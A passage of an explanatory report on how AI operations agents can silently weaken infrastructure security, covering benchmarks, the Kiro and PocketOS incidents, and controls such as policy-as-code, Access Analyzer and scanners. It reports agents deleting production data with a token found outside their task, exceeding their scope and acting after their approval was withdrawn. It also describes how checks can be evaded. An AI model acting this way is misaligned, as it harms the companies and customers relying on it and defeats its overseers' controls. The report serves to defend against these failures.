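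The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It grouped alerts correctly for 77.5% of faults and located the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. No method repaired more than 2.4%. The load was deliberately heavy, and one agent repaired half the faults when given only five. Because so few repairs succeeded, the main results provide little evidence of whether those repairs were secure.

None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, but the list of forbidden operations covers only reading a protected secret, deleting the benchmark's entire workspace in the cluster, and editing the benchmark's own rules. It does not include granting excessive permissions or switching off an audit log. None of the three forbidden operations was among the 19 tools that the agents received, so an agent would have had to look for another way to perform them.

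Tian and colleagues report the share of actions that fell outside the services a fault could have affected, but these actions do not lower an agent's main score. The highest share in the main results was 34.9%, for a simple agent using GPT-5.6 Luna. The same agent reached 59.3% in one extra run with Kimi K2.5 instead.

Some of the actions labeled out of scope may have been less harmful than the label suggests. The benchmark compares each action with the incident the agent cited as its reason. In the main runs with Kimi K2.5, the simple agent took 46 actions, and 44 of them affected a service that had a fault at the time, yet the benchmark counted 21.7% of its actions as out of scope. In some of these cases, the agent had probably changed a faulty service but cited the wrong incident.

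The opposite problem, counting an insecure repair as a success, matters more for security. It can happen inside the permitted area because the benchmark scores repairs by symptoms. For example, some of the faults deny a program a permission it needs. If an agent moved the program to an account with far greater powers, and the benchmark's tools allowed the change, the program would work again and the agent would receive full credit. Tian and colleagues do not report that this happened, but their measurements would not reveal it.

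A developer who trains or selects agents with such a score may therefore unintentionally favour insecure shortcuts. Both benchmarks could avoid this if their final check also included requests that should fail, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta's did.

### A block that also stopped the alerts

Monitoring can be lost even when an agent takes no shortcuts. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, built a practice network of 37 virtual machines and had automated agents defend it against a simulated intruder. Some agents followed fixed rules and others had learned by trial and error in a simulation, but none were language models. They all chose between two commands that the researchers had written in advance, one to switch a machine off and one to block its traffic to other parts of the network.

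The first version of the block command cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the system that collected security alerts. An agent that blocked a suspicious machine therefore received no further alerts from it, so it could not tell whether the intruder had left or was still active. The researchers noticed this and changed the command to let alerts through.

The fault lay in the design of the command, which gave the agents no way to choose a narrower block. An engineer who pressed a button with the same effect would have cut off the same alerts, so we can't use the case to judge whether agents are more careless than people. It does show that a company can approve a repair in advance, restrict an agent to that repair and still lose monitoring every time the agent uses it.

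The researchers' scoring would not have directly exposed the loss, because it penalized an agent for machines that the intruder had taken over or the defence had made unavailable, but not for machines that had stopped sending alerts. An operator could catch this kind of damage with a simple test after each change, such as triggering a harmless alert on the affected machine and confirming that it arrives.

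### What newer models do

The evidence is mixed on whether better models would solve much of this problem. Jha, Triedman and colleagues compared OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and found that five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including weakened transport security, became more common with each more capable model. These behaviours require some skill, since a model can't turn off a certificate check unless it knows how. Allowing GPT-5 to reason for longer did not make it safer. The researchers did fewer runs on the other models, so they treat the trend only as an indication.

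OpenAI later reported less of this behaviour in a newer model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, of whether a model will exceed its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests, OpenAI also reports that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to gain excessive access, destroy data or circumvent controls in realistic computer work.

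This is good evidence that greater capability does not inevitably lead agents to exceed the scope of a task. The improvement is large partly because Sol was a poor baseline. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says Sol is much worse in this respect than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

The true rate may also be above zero when the measured rate is 0%. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 trials, that is 3%. At that rate, a company whose agents attempt 20 difficult repairs a day would see an agent exceed its scope about four times a week. Ruling that out would take many more trials.

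The test also concerns where the agent acts, so it misses the central problem in the storage example. A model that never touches an unauthorised target could still choose the broad grant over the narrow one.

Anthropic reported in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, although it behaved better in the company's tests than models from other developers. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic calls an action reckless if it ignores an explicit or common-sense safety limit.

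Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If so, an operator may not be able to prevent similar actions just by adding another written rule to the agent's instructions.

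## Whether the agent or its permissions are at fault

An agent can break a written rule, but it cannot use a permission it has no way to obtain. When an agent does damage, the blame could therefore fall on its choice or on the permissions that made the choice possible. Amazon and the Financial Times emphasised different explanations in a February 2026 dispute over an AWS outage two months earlier.

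### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, had an outage in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to these sources, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

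Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The change went ahead without a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In its own statement, Amazon said the interruption was brief and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

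Both sides accept that Kiro was involved and that the engineer's role was too broad. Amazon didn't dispute the missing second approval in its statement, and it made peer review mandatory for production access after the incident. In the statement, it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment, so that claim rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and users configure what it may do. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether the engineer had changed that default or had approved the deletion.

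They also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to an older Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that user error caused both incidents and that the second did not affect a customer-facing service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be accurate if the second event disrupted only internal systems.

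Amazon mainly argued that a person using any other tool could have caused the same outage. Anyone with the same role could have, but that doesn't show that a person probably would have. Rebuilding an environment from its configuration files is an ordinary remedy on a test system, but on a live service most engineers would probably try something smaller first, because customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes. In the UnderSpecBench results, the scale of the possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which gives some reason to think they differ from engineers in this respect. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

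Narrower permissions would very likely have prevented this outage. If the role had lacked the right to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt would have failed with an error. Requiring a second approval would have given someone the chance to refuse.

Some Amazon staff seem to have given AI more weight when they reviewed later outages on the company's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. This puts the fault in how Amazon had introduced the tool, rather than in the model or the engineer alone. Nolan reports that somebody removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

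### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database through Railway, the company that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder and a Railway employee each published a detailed account.

According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent then ran one command that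 deleted the production volume and its backups in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the mistake described here is plausible. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. As quoted, the rule covers only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally forbid deleting a database.

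Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on whether the data survived. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but it also ran the recovery, so it was in a position to know.

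Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says PocketOS used the broadest type, which gives access to everything in an account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment. Railway concedes that its setup page did not make the right choice obvious.

The narrower tokens might not have helped. As Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. PocketOS used the token to manage domains that presumably led to its live service, so a narrower token would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

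The case against the agent is stronger here than in the Cost Explorer outage. Any engineer who could read the file could have run the same command, but few engineers fixing a credential in staging would have searched for somebody else's token, used it for an unrelated purpose and deleted a volume without checking which system depended on it.

An engineer with the same token would have had more protection, because people mostly used Railway's dashboard, which gave them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay there. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six security agencies, had warned that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and the original dashboard-only delay is a clear example.

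In both incidents, the agent made a choice that most engineers probably would not have made, and its permissions let the choice take effect. Permissions are easier to change than the model's judgement, so Amazon was right to start with them. But a company that classifies every such case as an access-control problem will not learn how often its agents make choices that its engineers would not. In the earlier model, narrower permissions reduce the number and severity of the weakening changes that agents can make, but *p* also depends on how agents use the permissions they keep.

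### What the incident collections contain

Neither incident was silent. Cost Explorer stopped working, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Other well-known cases weren't silent either. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website and lost its network, services and database. According to Nolan, a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. AWS support helped restore the data. The AI Incident Database also lists an agent from the software company Replit that reportedly destroyed production data during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

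The security company Adversa AI counted nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026, including the Cost Explorer outage, in which a coding agent destroyed data. It estimates that about half happened because users had switched off safeguards. The rest need another explanation, such as the agent's behaviour or the product's design.

Published cases in which an agent changed a setting and left a running system exposed are much harder to find. The largest relevant collection is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from Cyera, which sells data-security software. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They count 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

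The study's categories are deletion and other direct damage (137 cases), poor access control and bypassed safeguards (59), and exposure of data or secrets (22). These add up to 218, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Some cases may belong to more than one category.

The 59 access-control cases sound closest to the storage example, but those that Halamish and Tokarev describe are different. In one, Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between a user's trading accounts when the user had asked it only to close a position. In another, it created a Google Cloud project and billing setup without permission. The 137 cases of direct damage include 23 "silent" failures, such as invented records and tests that falsely pass, which corrupt data or code but don't open it to outsiders. The exposure cases include a publicly accessible database at Sears Home Services, but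 Halamish and Tokarev do not say that an agent chose its settings. None of the examples shows an agent weakening the configuration of infrastructure it managed.

The nearest cases involve AI tools that build applications. *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers publicly accessible apps, many built by non-experts, and attributes the exposure partly to the tools' default settings. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that an internet scan found about 380,000 publicly reachable assets made with such tools, of which roughly 5,000 (1.3%) exposed sensitive information with no access controls. According to the security vendor Curity, a misconfigured database at Moltbook, an AI-written social network for AI agents, exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access keys.

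Outside researchers found the Moltbook database and the 5,000 exposed assets because both were reachable from the internet. A scan from outside would not reveal that a reporting service has permission to read the payroll bucket.

### Why silent cases rarely enter the record

A case reaches a public collection only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to an agent and discloses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 100 deletions and 100 silent exposures. Companies notice 90% of the deletions, trace all of those to the agent and disclose 10% of them, so nine become public. They notice 10% of the exposures, trace half of those and disclose 2% of the traced cases, so the expected number of public cases is 0.1. The public record would then contain about 90 times as many deletions as exposures, even though agents caused equal numbers of each.

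The tracing step is especially hard when an agent uses an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did. A year later, the log may show only that the engineer widened a role. Halamish and Tokarev also point out that a company can quietly reverse an unwanted permission change, or overlook it until after a breach, by which time nobody can tell where it came from. Cyera benefits if customers believe in a large hidden problem, but the argument does not depend on Cyera's data.

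The collections' rules may widen the gap. In OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), the monitor's software classified a news story as an incident because harm had already happened, rather than being merely plausible. An excessive permission that nobody has used might not meet that test, even if a newspaper reported it.

A survey can include events that were never made public, but only if somebody noticed them. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. The figure suggests that public collections miss most such events, but acting out of scope can mean anything from reading the wrong file to opening a database. The lack of published silent cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and doesn't suggest that they are common.

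### Ways to narrow an agent's permissions

A company can start by giving each agent its own identity, so that the agent doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions and the logs show which changes it made. Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never exceed the permissions of the user it represents. That rule is too weak for operations work, because the user may be a senior engineer with access to almost everything. According to the newspaper, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, so it would have satisfied this rule. A stricter rule would allow an action only if both the user and the current task require it.

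*Short-lived credentials* stop working after a set time. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which issues these after the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The server stores no token on the user's machine and offers only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent that can also run ordinary commands may still find an older token in a file. Expiry also limits only how long the agent can act, so if it uses a ten-minute credential to make a storage bucket public, the bucket stays public after the credential expires.

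A company can also separate diagnosis from repair. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide an operations agent into parts with different powers. An Observer plans the work but cannot run commands. A Probe runs read-only commands, such as fetching logs. An Executor makes changes, using only commands from an approved list, after the Observer decides there is enough evidence. A fourth part condenses the output for the Observer.

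The restrictions did not make this agent less effective. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI completed 7 of 13 repair tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 3 for Stratus and 1 for the benchmark's reference agent. Yang and colleagues credit the separation, which lets the agent investigate without the risk of breaking anything. But AOI also handles memory differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the separation. The reference agent, which has no such separation, completed 10 of the 13 tasks with the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark did not measure whether a repair left the system more exposed.

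Read-only access has its own risks. The PocketOS agent was able to delete the database because it had read a token in a file. A diagnostic agent should therefore be unable to read stored credentials, even though this makes it harder to diagnose faults caused by wrong or expired ones, which are common.

### Checking authority at the moment of change

An approval can become invalid after an agent reads it but before the agent acts. Suppose an engineer approves a release that takes the agent ten minutes to prepare, then withdraws the approval five minutes into the preparation. The release will still go ahead unless something checks the approval again.

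*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published and since-corrected security flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user could not see. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, a product ran a script that the user had approved, even though somebody had since rewritten it.

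The proposed remedy is *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes the change checks, in the same indivisible step, that a current approval covers this exact operation and target, and that the facts behind the approval still hold. The same approval must satisfy every check. Suppose a record is now at version 8. Approval 3 is still valid but applies to version 7, while approval 4 applies to version 8 but has been withdrawn. If a system checks separately whether any approval is valid and whether any approval names the current version, both checks will pass, even though no valid approval covers a change to version 8.

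Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice a change in their authority without being told. Their instructions allowed them to modify the system only while the approval and its conditions held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of its conditions changed midway without any notice. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the task without authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the service notified them of the change, the figures fell to 1 and 0. When they could look up the current status but were not prompted to, the figures were 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 for Sonnet.

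These models mostly obeyed a withdrawal of permission they knew about, so the main problem was missing information. The agents could not have detected some of the changes with the tools available, and an engineer would have missed those too. A check inside the service works whether or not the agent looks for a withdrawal. In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 published software to production after a silent withdrawal in all 12 runs without the check and in none of the 12 runs with it. In 11 of the runs with the check, the agent then published to staging, which its instructions allowed as a fallback.

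The commit-time check ensures that a change matches its approval, but it does not test whether the approval was wise. If an administrator approves `s3:*` on every resource, the check will allow it.

### Defaults and official guidance

Commercial operations agents already have some of these limits. Microsoft blocks Azure SRE Agent from running delete commands, which would prevent it from deleting an environment as Kiro reportedly did. The block would not prevent it from assigning an overly broad role if its identity has permission to assign roles. New incident response plans default to autonomous mode, so if a team keeps the default settings, the agent may act without approval during incidents, when engineers are under the most pressure to restore service.

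AWS's operations agent waits for a person to approve the exact repair. Santos-Grueiro recommends tying approval to a particular change in this way. The rule is also stricter than the arrangement the Financial Times described for Kiro in December 2025.

The six security agencies recommend least privilege, but their hypothetical agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots shows that it can be hard to apply. A company could withhold the right to change update settings, but an agent that schedules maintenance may need that right for its ordinary work.

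### When the repair needs the dangerous permission

The table considers whether each control would have prevented the two incidents and the broad storage grant from the first part.

| Control | Cost Explorer outage | PocketOS deletion | Broad storage grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, narrower identity | Yes, if it could not delete environments | No, the agent found another credential | No, if the agent's job includes editing policies |
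| Short-lived credentials | No | Probably, if the token had expired | No |
| Read-only diagnosis and a list of permitted changes | Yes, if the list left out deletion | Only if the agent could not run other commands | Only if the list also limited what a policy may contain |
| Approval of the exact change, checked as it takes effect | Yes, if the approver refused | Yes, if Railway required it and the approver refused | Yes, if the approver refused |

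Least privilege works best against the two deletions, because neither agent needed the right to delete production systems for its task. The agent in the storage example, however, needs the right it misuses. It has to add a permission to the service's policy to restore the report, and in AWS the right to edit a policy does not by itself limit how much access the new version can grant. Similarly, an agent that can open a firewall to one trusted address can usually open it to the whole internet.

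In Kubernetes, an account can normally grant only permissions that it already holds. This stops an agent with few permissions from creating an account with more. But an agent that repairs permissions for fifty services must then hold every permission that any of them might need, which makes the agent a more valuable target.

AWS lets an administrator set a *permissions boundary*, which limits what a role's own policies can grant it. If the reporting service's boundary allowed only reading from storage, the broad statement could not let it delete backups or turn off logging. The statement could still let it read the payroll files, unless somebody had worked out in advance which folders the service might need and restricted the boundary to those. The agent must also lack permission to loosen the boundary. Organisation-wide deny rules set similar limits across accounts, and no single account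 can override them.

A company could also restrict the agent to restoring earlier versions of a policy. This would have been enough in the storage example, because the service had the right permission until an engineer removed it that day. The agent could not have granted `s3:*` unless an earlier version had contained it. But the agent could not help a new service that had never had the permission it needed, and restoring an old version would also bring back any other permissions that the engineer had been right to remove.

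## What policy-as-code checks can block

Policy-as-code checks can limit what an agent writes into a permission policy, even when the agent is allowed to edit it. In the earlier model, these checks raise *c*, the share of weakening changes that never reach production.

### From a planned change to a refusal

Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source program for such checks, with its own rule language called Rego. In the process described in its *Terraform* guide, Terraform computes a plan, and a second command converts the plan into JSON, a text format for labelled data. The JSON includes a list named `resource_changes`. Each entry gives the type of resource, the action (such as `create`, `update` or `delete`) and the resource's settings before and after the change. Open Policy Agent applies the rules to this data, and the pipeline continues or stops depending on the result.

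Suppose the reporting service's permissions are in Terraform files and the agent proposes the broad repair, every storage action on every resource. This rule would refuse it:

```rego
package storage

deny contains message if {
    some item in input.resource_changes
    item.type == "aws_iam_role_policy"
    policy := json.unmarshal(item.change.after.policy)
    some statement in policy.Statement
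    statement.Effect == "Allow"
    statement.Action == "s3:*"
    statement.Resource == "*"
    message := sprintf("%s allows all storage actions everywhere", [item.address])
}
```

The rule searches the planned changes for policies attached to a role (`aws_iam_role_policy` in Terraform). It parses each policy and checks whether a single statement allows `s3:*` on `*`. If one does, the rule adds a message to the `deny` set, and the pipeline rejects any plan for which that set is not empty. The narrow repair, which allows reading files in one folder, adds no message and goes ahead.

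### Excessive grants that pass

This rule compares text, so a different wording can get past it. AWS also accepts a list of actions, and the rule would miss `["s3:*"]` because it expects a single piece of text. A better-written rule would handle both forms, but it could still let through a grant like this one:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
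  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-company-data/*"
}
```

This grant lets the reporting service overwrite and delete every file in the bucket, though the service only needs to read the `sales` folder. The grant looks fairly careful because it names three actions and one bucket. A rule against all asterisks would block it, but would also block the correct repair, whose resource ends in `sales/*`.

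The company could instead list what each service may do and refuse everything else. Open Policy Agent can use other data alongside the plan, so the list could be a separate file. Someone would have to record that the reporting service reads sales files and nothing more, and update the entry whenever the service changes.

According to Open Policy Agent, some values in a plan are also unknown until Terraform applies it, such as identifiers that the cloud provider assigns to new resources. If a policy refers to a bucket that the same plan will create, the policy's text may be missing from the plan. The rule above would then have nothing to unpack and add no message, so the change would pass. A safer rule would reject any change whose policy it cannot read.

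The guide's example shows how easily a rule can fail to do what it was meant to do. The rule scores each plan by adding 10 points for creating a group of servers, 100 for deleting a group and 1 for creating a single server. It automatically approves a plan that scores below 30 and does not change IAM, AWS's system for identities and permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

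The IAM condition, however, looks for a resource type named exactly `aws_iam`. Terraform's types for AWS permissions have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role_policy`, so the condition as printed would never match a real change to permissions. A plan containing only the broad storage grant would score zero and receive automatic approval. This is a teaching example and the fix is simple. But the rule runs without an error, so a team that copied it would find the gap only by testing a change that the rule should block.

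### Comparing what two policies allow

*Semantic analysis* avoids the problem of wording by working out which requests a policy would allow. AWS offers it in IAM Access Analyzer, which uses logical solvers, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*. Vatsa and colleagues also used logical solvers in their study of GPT-4's policies. One of the service's checks determines whether a new policy allows any request that a reference policy does not. Another tests whether a policy allows particular actions or resources, and a third tests whether it could allow public access to a resource.

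AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the existing policy lets users start and stop a machine only if its owner tag matches their username. The new policy lists the same two actions but drops the condition. It fails AWS's check because it allows more requests than the existing one, a change that a rule that compared only the lists of actions would not detect.

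In another example, the company forbids `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, the action that deletes a database table, and a developer's policy grants `dynamodb:Delete*`. The policy fails the check even though the forbidden name doesn't appear in it, because the wildcard includes that action. AWS also shows the check rejecting a policy that would let its holder stop CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. A company could use this to prevent the loss of audit logging, a common form of silent degradation.

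The solvers occasionally cannot determine whether a policy grants the access being checked. The check then fails the policy, which risks a false alarm but avoids a missed weakness. The check also uses only the policies it receives, so it cannot determine, for example, whether an account belongs to the company or whether a bucket contains payroll files.

The result depends heavily on which policy the check uses as its reference. In the storage example, the current policy no longer lets the service read the sales files, so any edit that restores the report must grant new access. If the check compares edits with the current policy, it rejects the correct repair along with repairs that grant too much.

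The policy from the day before would be a better reference. The table is based on the assumption that it allowed the service to read the sales folder and nothing else.

| Proposed grant | Text rule above | New access compared with the broken policy | New access compared with the previous day's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales folder | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Read, overwrite and delete files throughout the bucket | Passes | Fails | Fails |
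| All storage actions on every resource | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A new service has no earlier policy to compare against, so the company can write a reference policy that sets the maximum permissions, as AWS does in an example that reserves a group of sensitive roles. But if that maximum allows services to write anywhere in `example-company-data`, the three-action grant will pass the check.

Access Analyzer also does not block anything by itself. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes the new-access check as an optional step for people editing a policy in the web console. Teams can also run the checks from the command line or in a pipeline. In AWS's demonstration, the pipeline runs them on each pull request and posts any failure as a comment. An agent that sends a new policy straight to AWS can skip these checks.

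### Where a check still applies

Whether an agent can avoid a rule therefore depends on where the company enforces it.

| Point of enforcement | What the check examines | Does it cover an agent's direct commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan before merging | The configuration files | No |
| Plan check | The changes Terraform intends to make | No |
| Kubernetes admission control | Requests to change objects in a cluster | Yes, within that cluster |
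| Organisation-wide deny rules | Requests to the cloud provider | Yes, with some exempt accounts and roles |

A scan of the files gives the earliest warning, before anyone merges the change. A plan check runs later but covers more, because Terraform has filled in many of the values that the files leave to variables. It can also examine how a change will take effect. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, which covers the company's hosted service, includes a rule against workspaces that apply successful plans automatically. Teams can comply by switching to manual approval, which restores the prompt that many automated pipelines skip. None of these checks stop an agent from changing a bucket policy through AWS's command-line tool.

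#### Inside a Kubernetes cluster

Every change to a Kubernetes cluster's objects goes through a central program called the API server. Kubernetes can run *admission control* there, after confirming the sender's identity and permission but before storing the change. The process is the same whether the request comes from a pipeline, an engineer or an agent.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes admission control one layer of a seven-layer design for running agents on Kubernetes. The other layers include separate identities, sandboxes for generated code, network limits and monitoring. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything the agent does, for instance by planting instructions in a log it reads, so the controls must work however the model behaves.

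One sample rule in the paper applies to accounts in a part of the cluster reserved for agents. It stops them from deleting two common types of workload, reducing a workload of either type to zero running copies, or changing one in the parts of the cluster that hold Kubernetes' own components or the agents themselves. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions are too coarse for this because they can allow an account to change the number of copies but cannot make an exception for zero.

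The design blocks scaling to zero at a second point, a gateway between the agent and its tools, where a Rego rule checks the details of each call, such as the number of copies requested. The gateway can make finer distinctions than the API server because it has more information, including which user the agent is working for. But an agent with a stolen credential might bypass the gateway by calling the API server directly. The admission rule would still apply if the credential belonged to an account it covers.

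The sample rule recognises agents by their account names, so it would not apply to an agent using an engineer's account, as Kiro reportedly did. This is another reason to give each agent its own identity. Podala Narasimha reasons through four attacks on the design but reports no measurements, so it is not yet clear how often the layers would stop a real agent or how much they would slow it down.

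#### Across a company's cloud accounts

A company can limit AWS permissions, which a cluster's admission control does not govern, with two kinds of organisation-wide policy. *Service control policies* limit what the company's own users and roles can do, and *resource control policies* limit what anyone can do to its resources.

If a bucket's own policy admits users from another organisation, a service control policy on the bucket's account has no effect on those users, because it covers only the company's own people and programs (AWS, *Service control policies (SCPs)*). A resource control policy does apply to them, even if the bucket's policy gives everyone full access (AWS, *Resource control policies (RCPs)*). Such a policy can, for example, ban all outside access to a company's buckets (AWS, 2024).

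The organisation's limits restrict what the reporting service can do with the broad grant, much as a permissions boundary would. They don't check the text of a new policy as the Rego rule does, so AWS will normally accept the grant.

These limits are often the best available protection for an agent that issues commands directly, but neither kind covers an organisation's management account, so a company should not run an operations agent there. They also exempt certain roles that AWS's own services use, and resource control policies work with only some AWS services.

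A badly written limit can cause an outage. AWS's *Resource control policy examples* warns that deny rules can block legitimate use unless the company adds exceptions for it. AWS recommends trying a new limit on one or a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation. A company that rushes to add a deny rule after an incident could stop its engineers from fixing the next one.

### How much scanners miss

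Many companies start with a scanner that comes with its own rules, and the results depend on which scanner they choose. When Shaw ran three scanners on the same 1,196 model-written files from GenIaC-SecBench, Checkov raised 14,017 findings, KICS 14,033 and Trivy 10,753. Checkov and KICS may have found different weaknesses despite their nearly equal totals, and Trivy may have missed more weaknesses or raised fewer false alarms. To find out which, a researcher has to know in advance what is wrong with each file.

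In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (2026), Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues tested ten scanners with their default rules. They collected 79 security recommendations, 67 from published guidelines and 12 from their own experience, and wrote 241 configuration files that each broke exactly one of them. A scanner got credit for a recommendation if it caught at least one of the files that broke it.

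| Scanner | Built-in Kubernetes rules | Weaknesses found, of 79 | Permission weaknesses found, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 (54.4%) | 12 |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 (53.2%) | 10 |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 (51.9%) | 7 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 34 (43.0%) | 3 |
| Checkov | 113 | 30 (38.0%) | 5 |

The other five scanners found less than a third of the weaknesses. The number of rules did not reliably predict performance, since Polaris did better than Kubescape with about a sixth as many rules.

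The scanners did particularly badly on permissions, the subject of the storage example. Even KICS found fewer than half of the 26 permission weaknesses. A likely reason is that general-purpose rules are written without knowledge of which permissions a particular program, such as the task-management application, needs. The scanners' developers may also have given permissions less attention.

False alarms were a much smaller problem for some scanners. Krieger and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of weaknesses found with the share of alerts that were correct. Working backwards from these scores shows that nearly every alert from KICS, Trivy and Checkov was correct, compared with a little over half of Kubescape's. The test files were secure apart from one planted fault, so real files could produce more false alarms.

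Scanners for GitHub Actions workflows show the usual trade-off between missing weaknesses and raising false alarms. These workflows are files that tell GitHub how to test, build and deploy a program automatically, so a weakness in one can expose the deployment process itself. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared scanners' findings with weaknesses that the researchers had confirmed by hand. The scanner zizmor found 59% of the weaknesses, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. Another, poutine, found only 11%, but 57% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 real weaknesses, zizmor would therefore raise about 200 false alarms and poutine about 8.

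Frizbee, a narrower scanner, did much better. It looks for dependencies that a workflow has not fixed to an exact version, and it found 73% of the cases with no false alarms. Its rule is easier to apply than a judgement about whether a permission is excessive, because the file shows whether a version is fixed.

Scanners also rate the severity of the same problem differently. In Krieger and colleagues' comparison, the ratings for one missing setting ranged from 0.1 to 9.5 on a ten-point scale. The setting prevents a program from writing to its own core file system. If a company blocks only serious findings, its choice of scanner can determine whether a change without this setting is deployed.

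If a company blocked every configuration with a scanner finding, it would reject most of what models write. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* gave models the Checkov and Trivy reports on their own configurations and asked for one revision. The share of GPT-5.4's configurations that met Trivy's rules rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its results on Checkov's rules barely improved. Claude Opus 4 improved the most on Checkov's rules but still reached only 20.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to the fixes required, since Trivy's reports point to specific settings, while Checkov's rules often require adding resources, such as encryption keys or logging.

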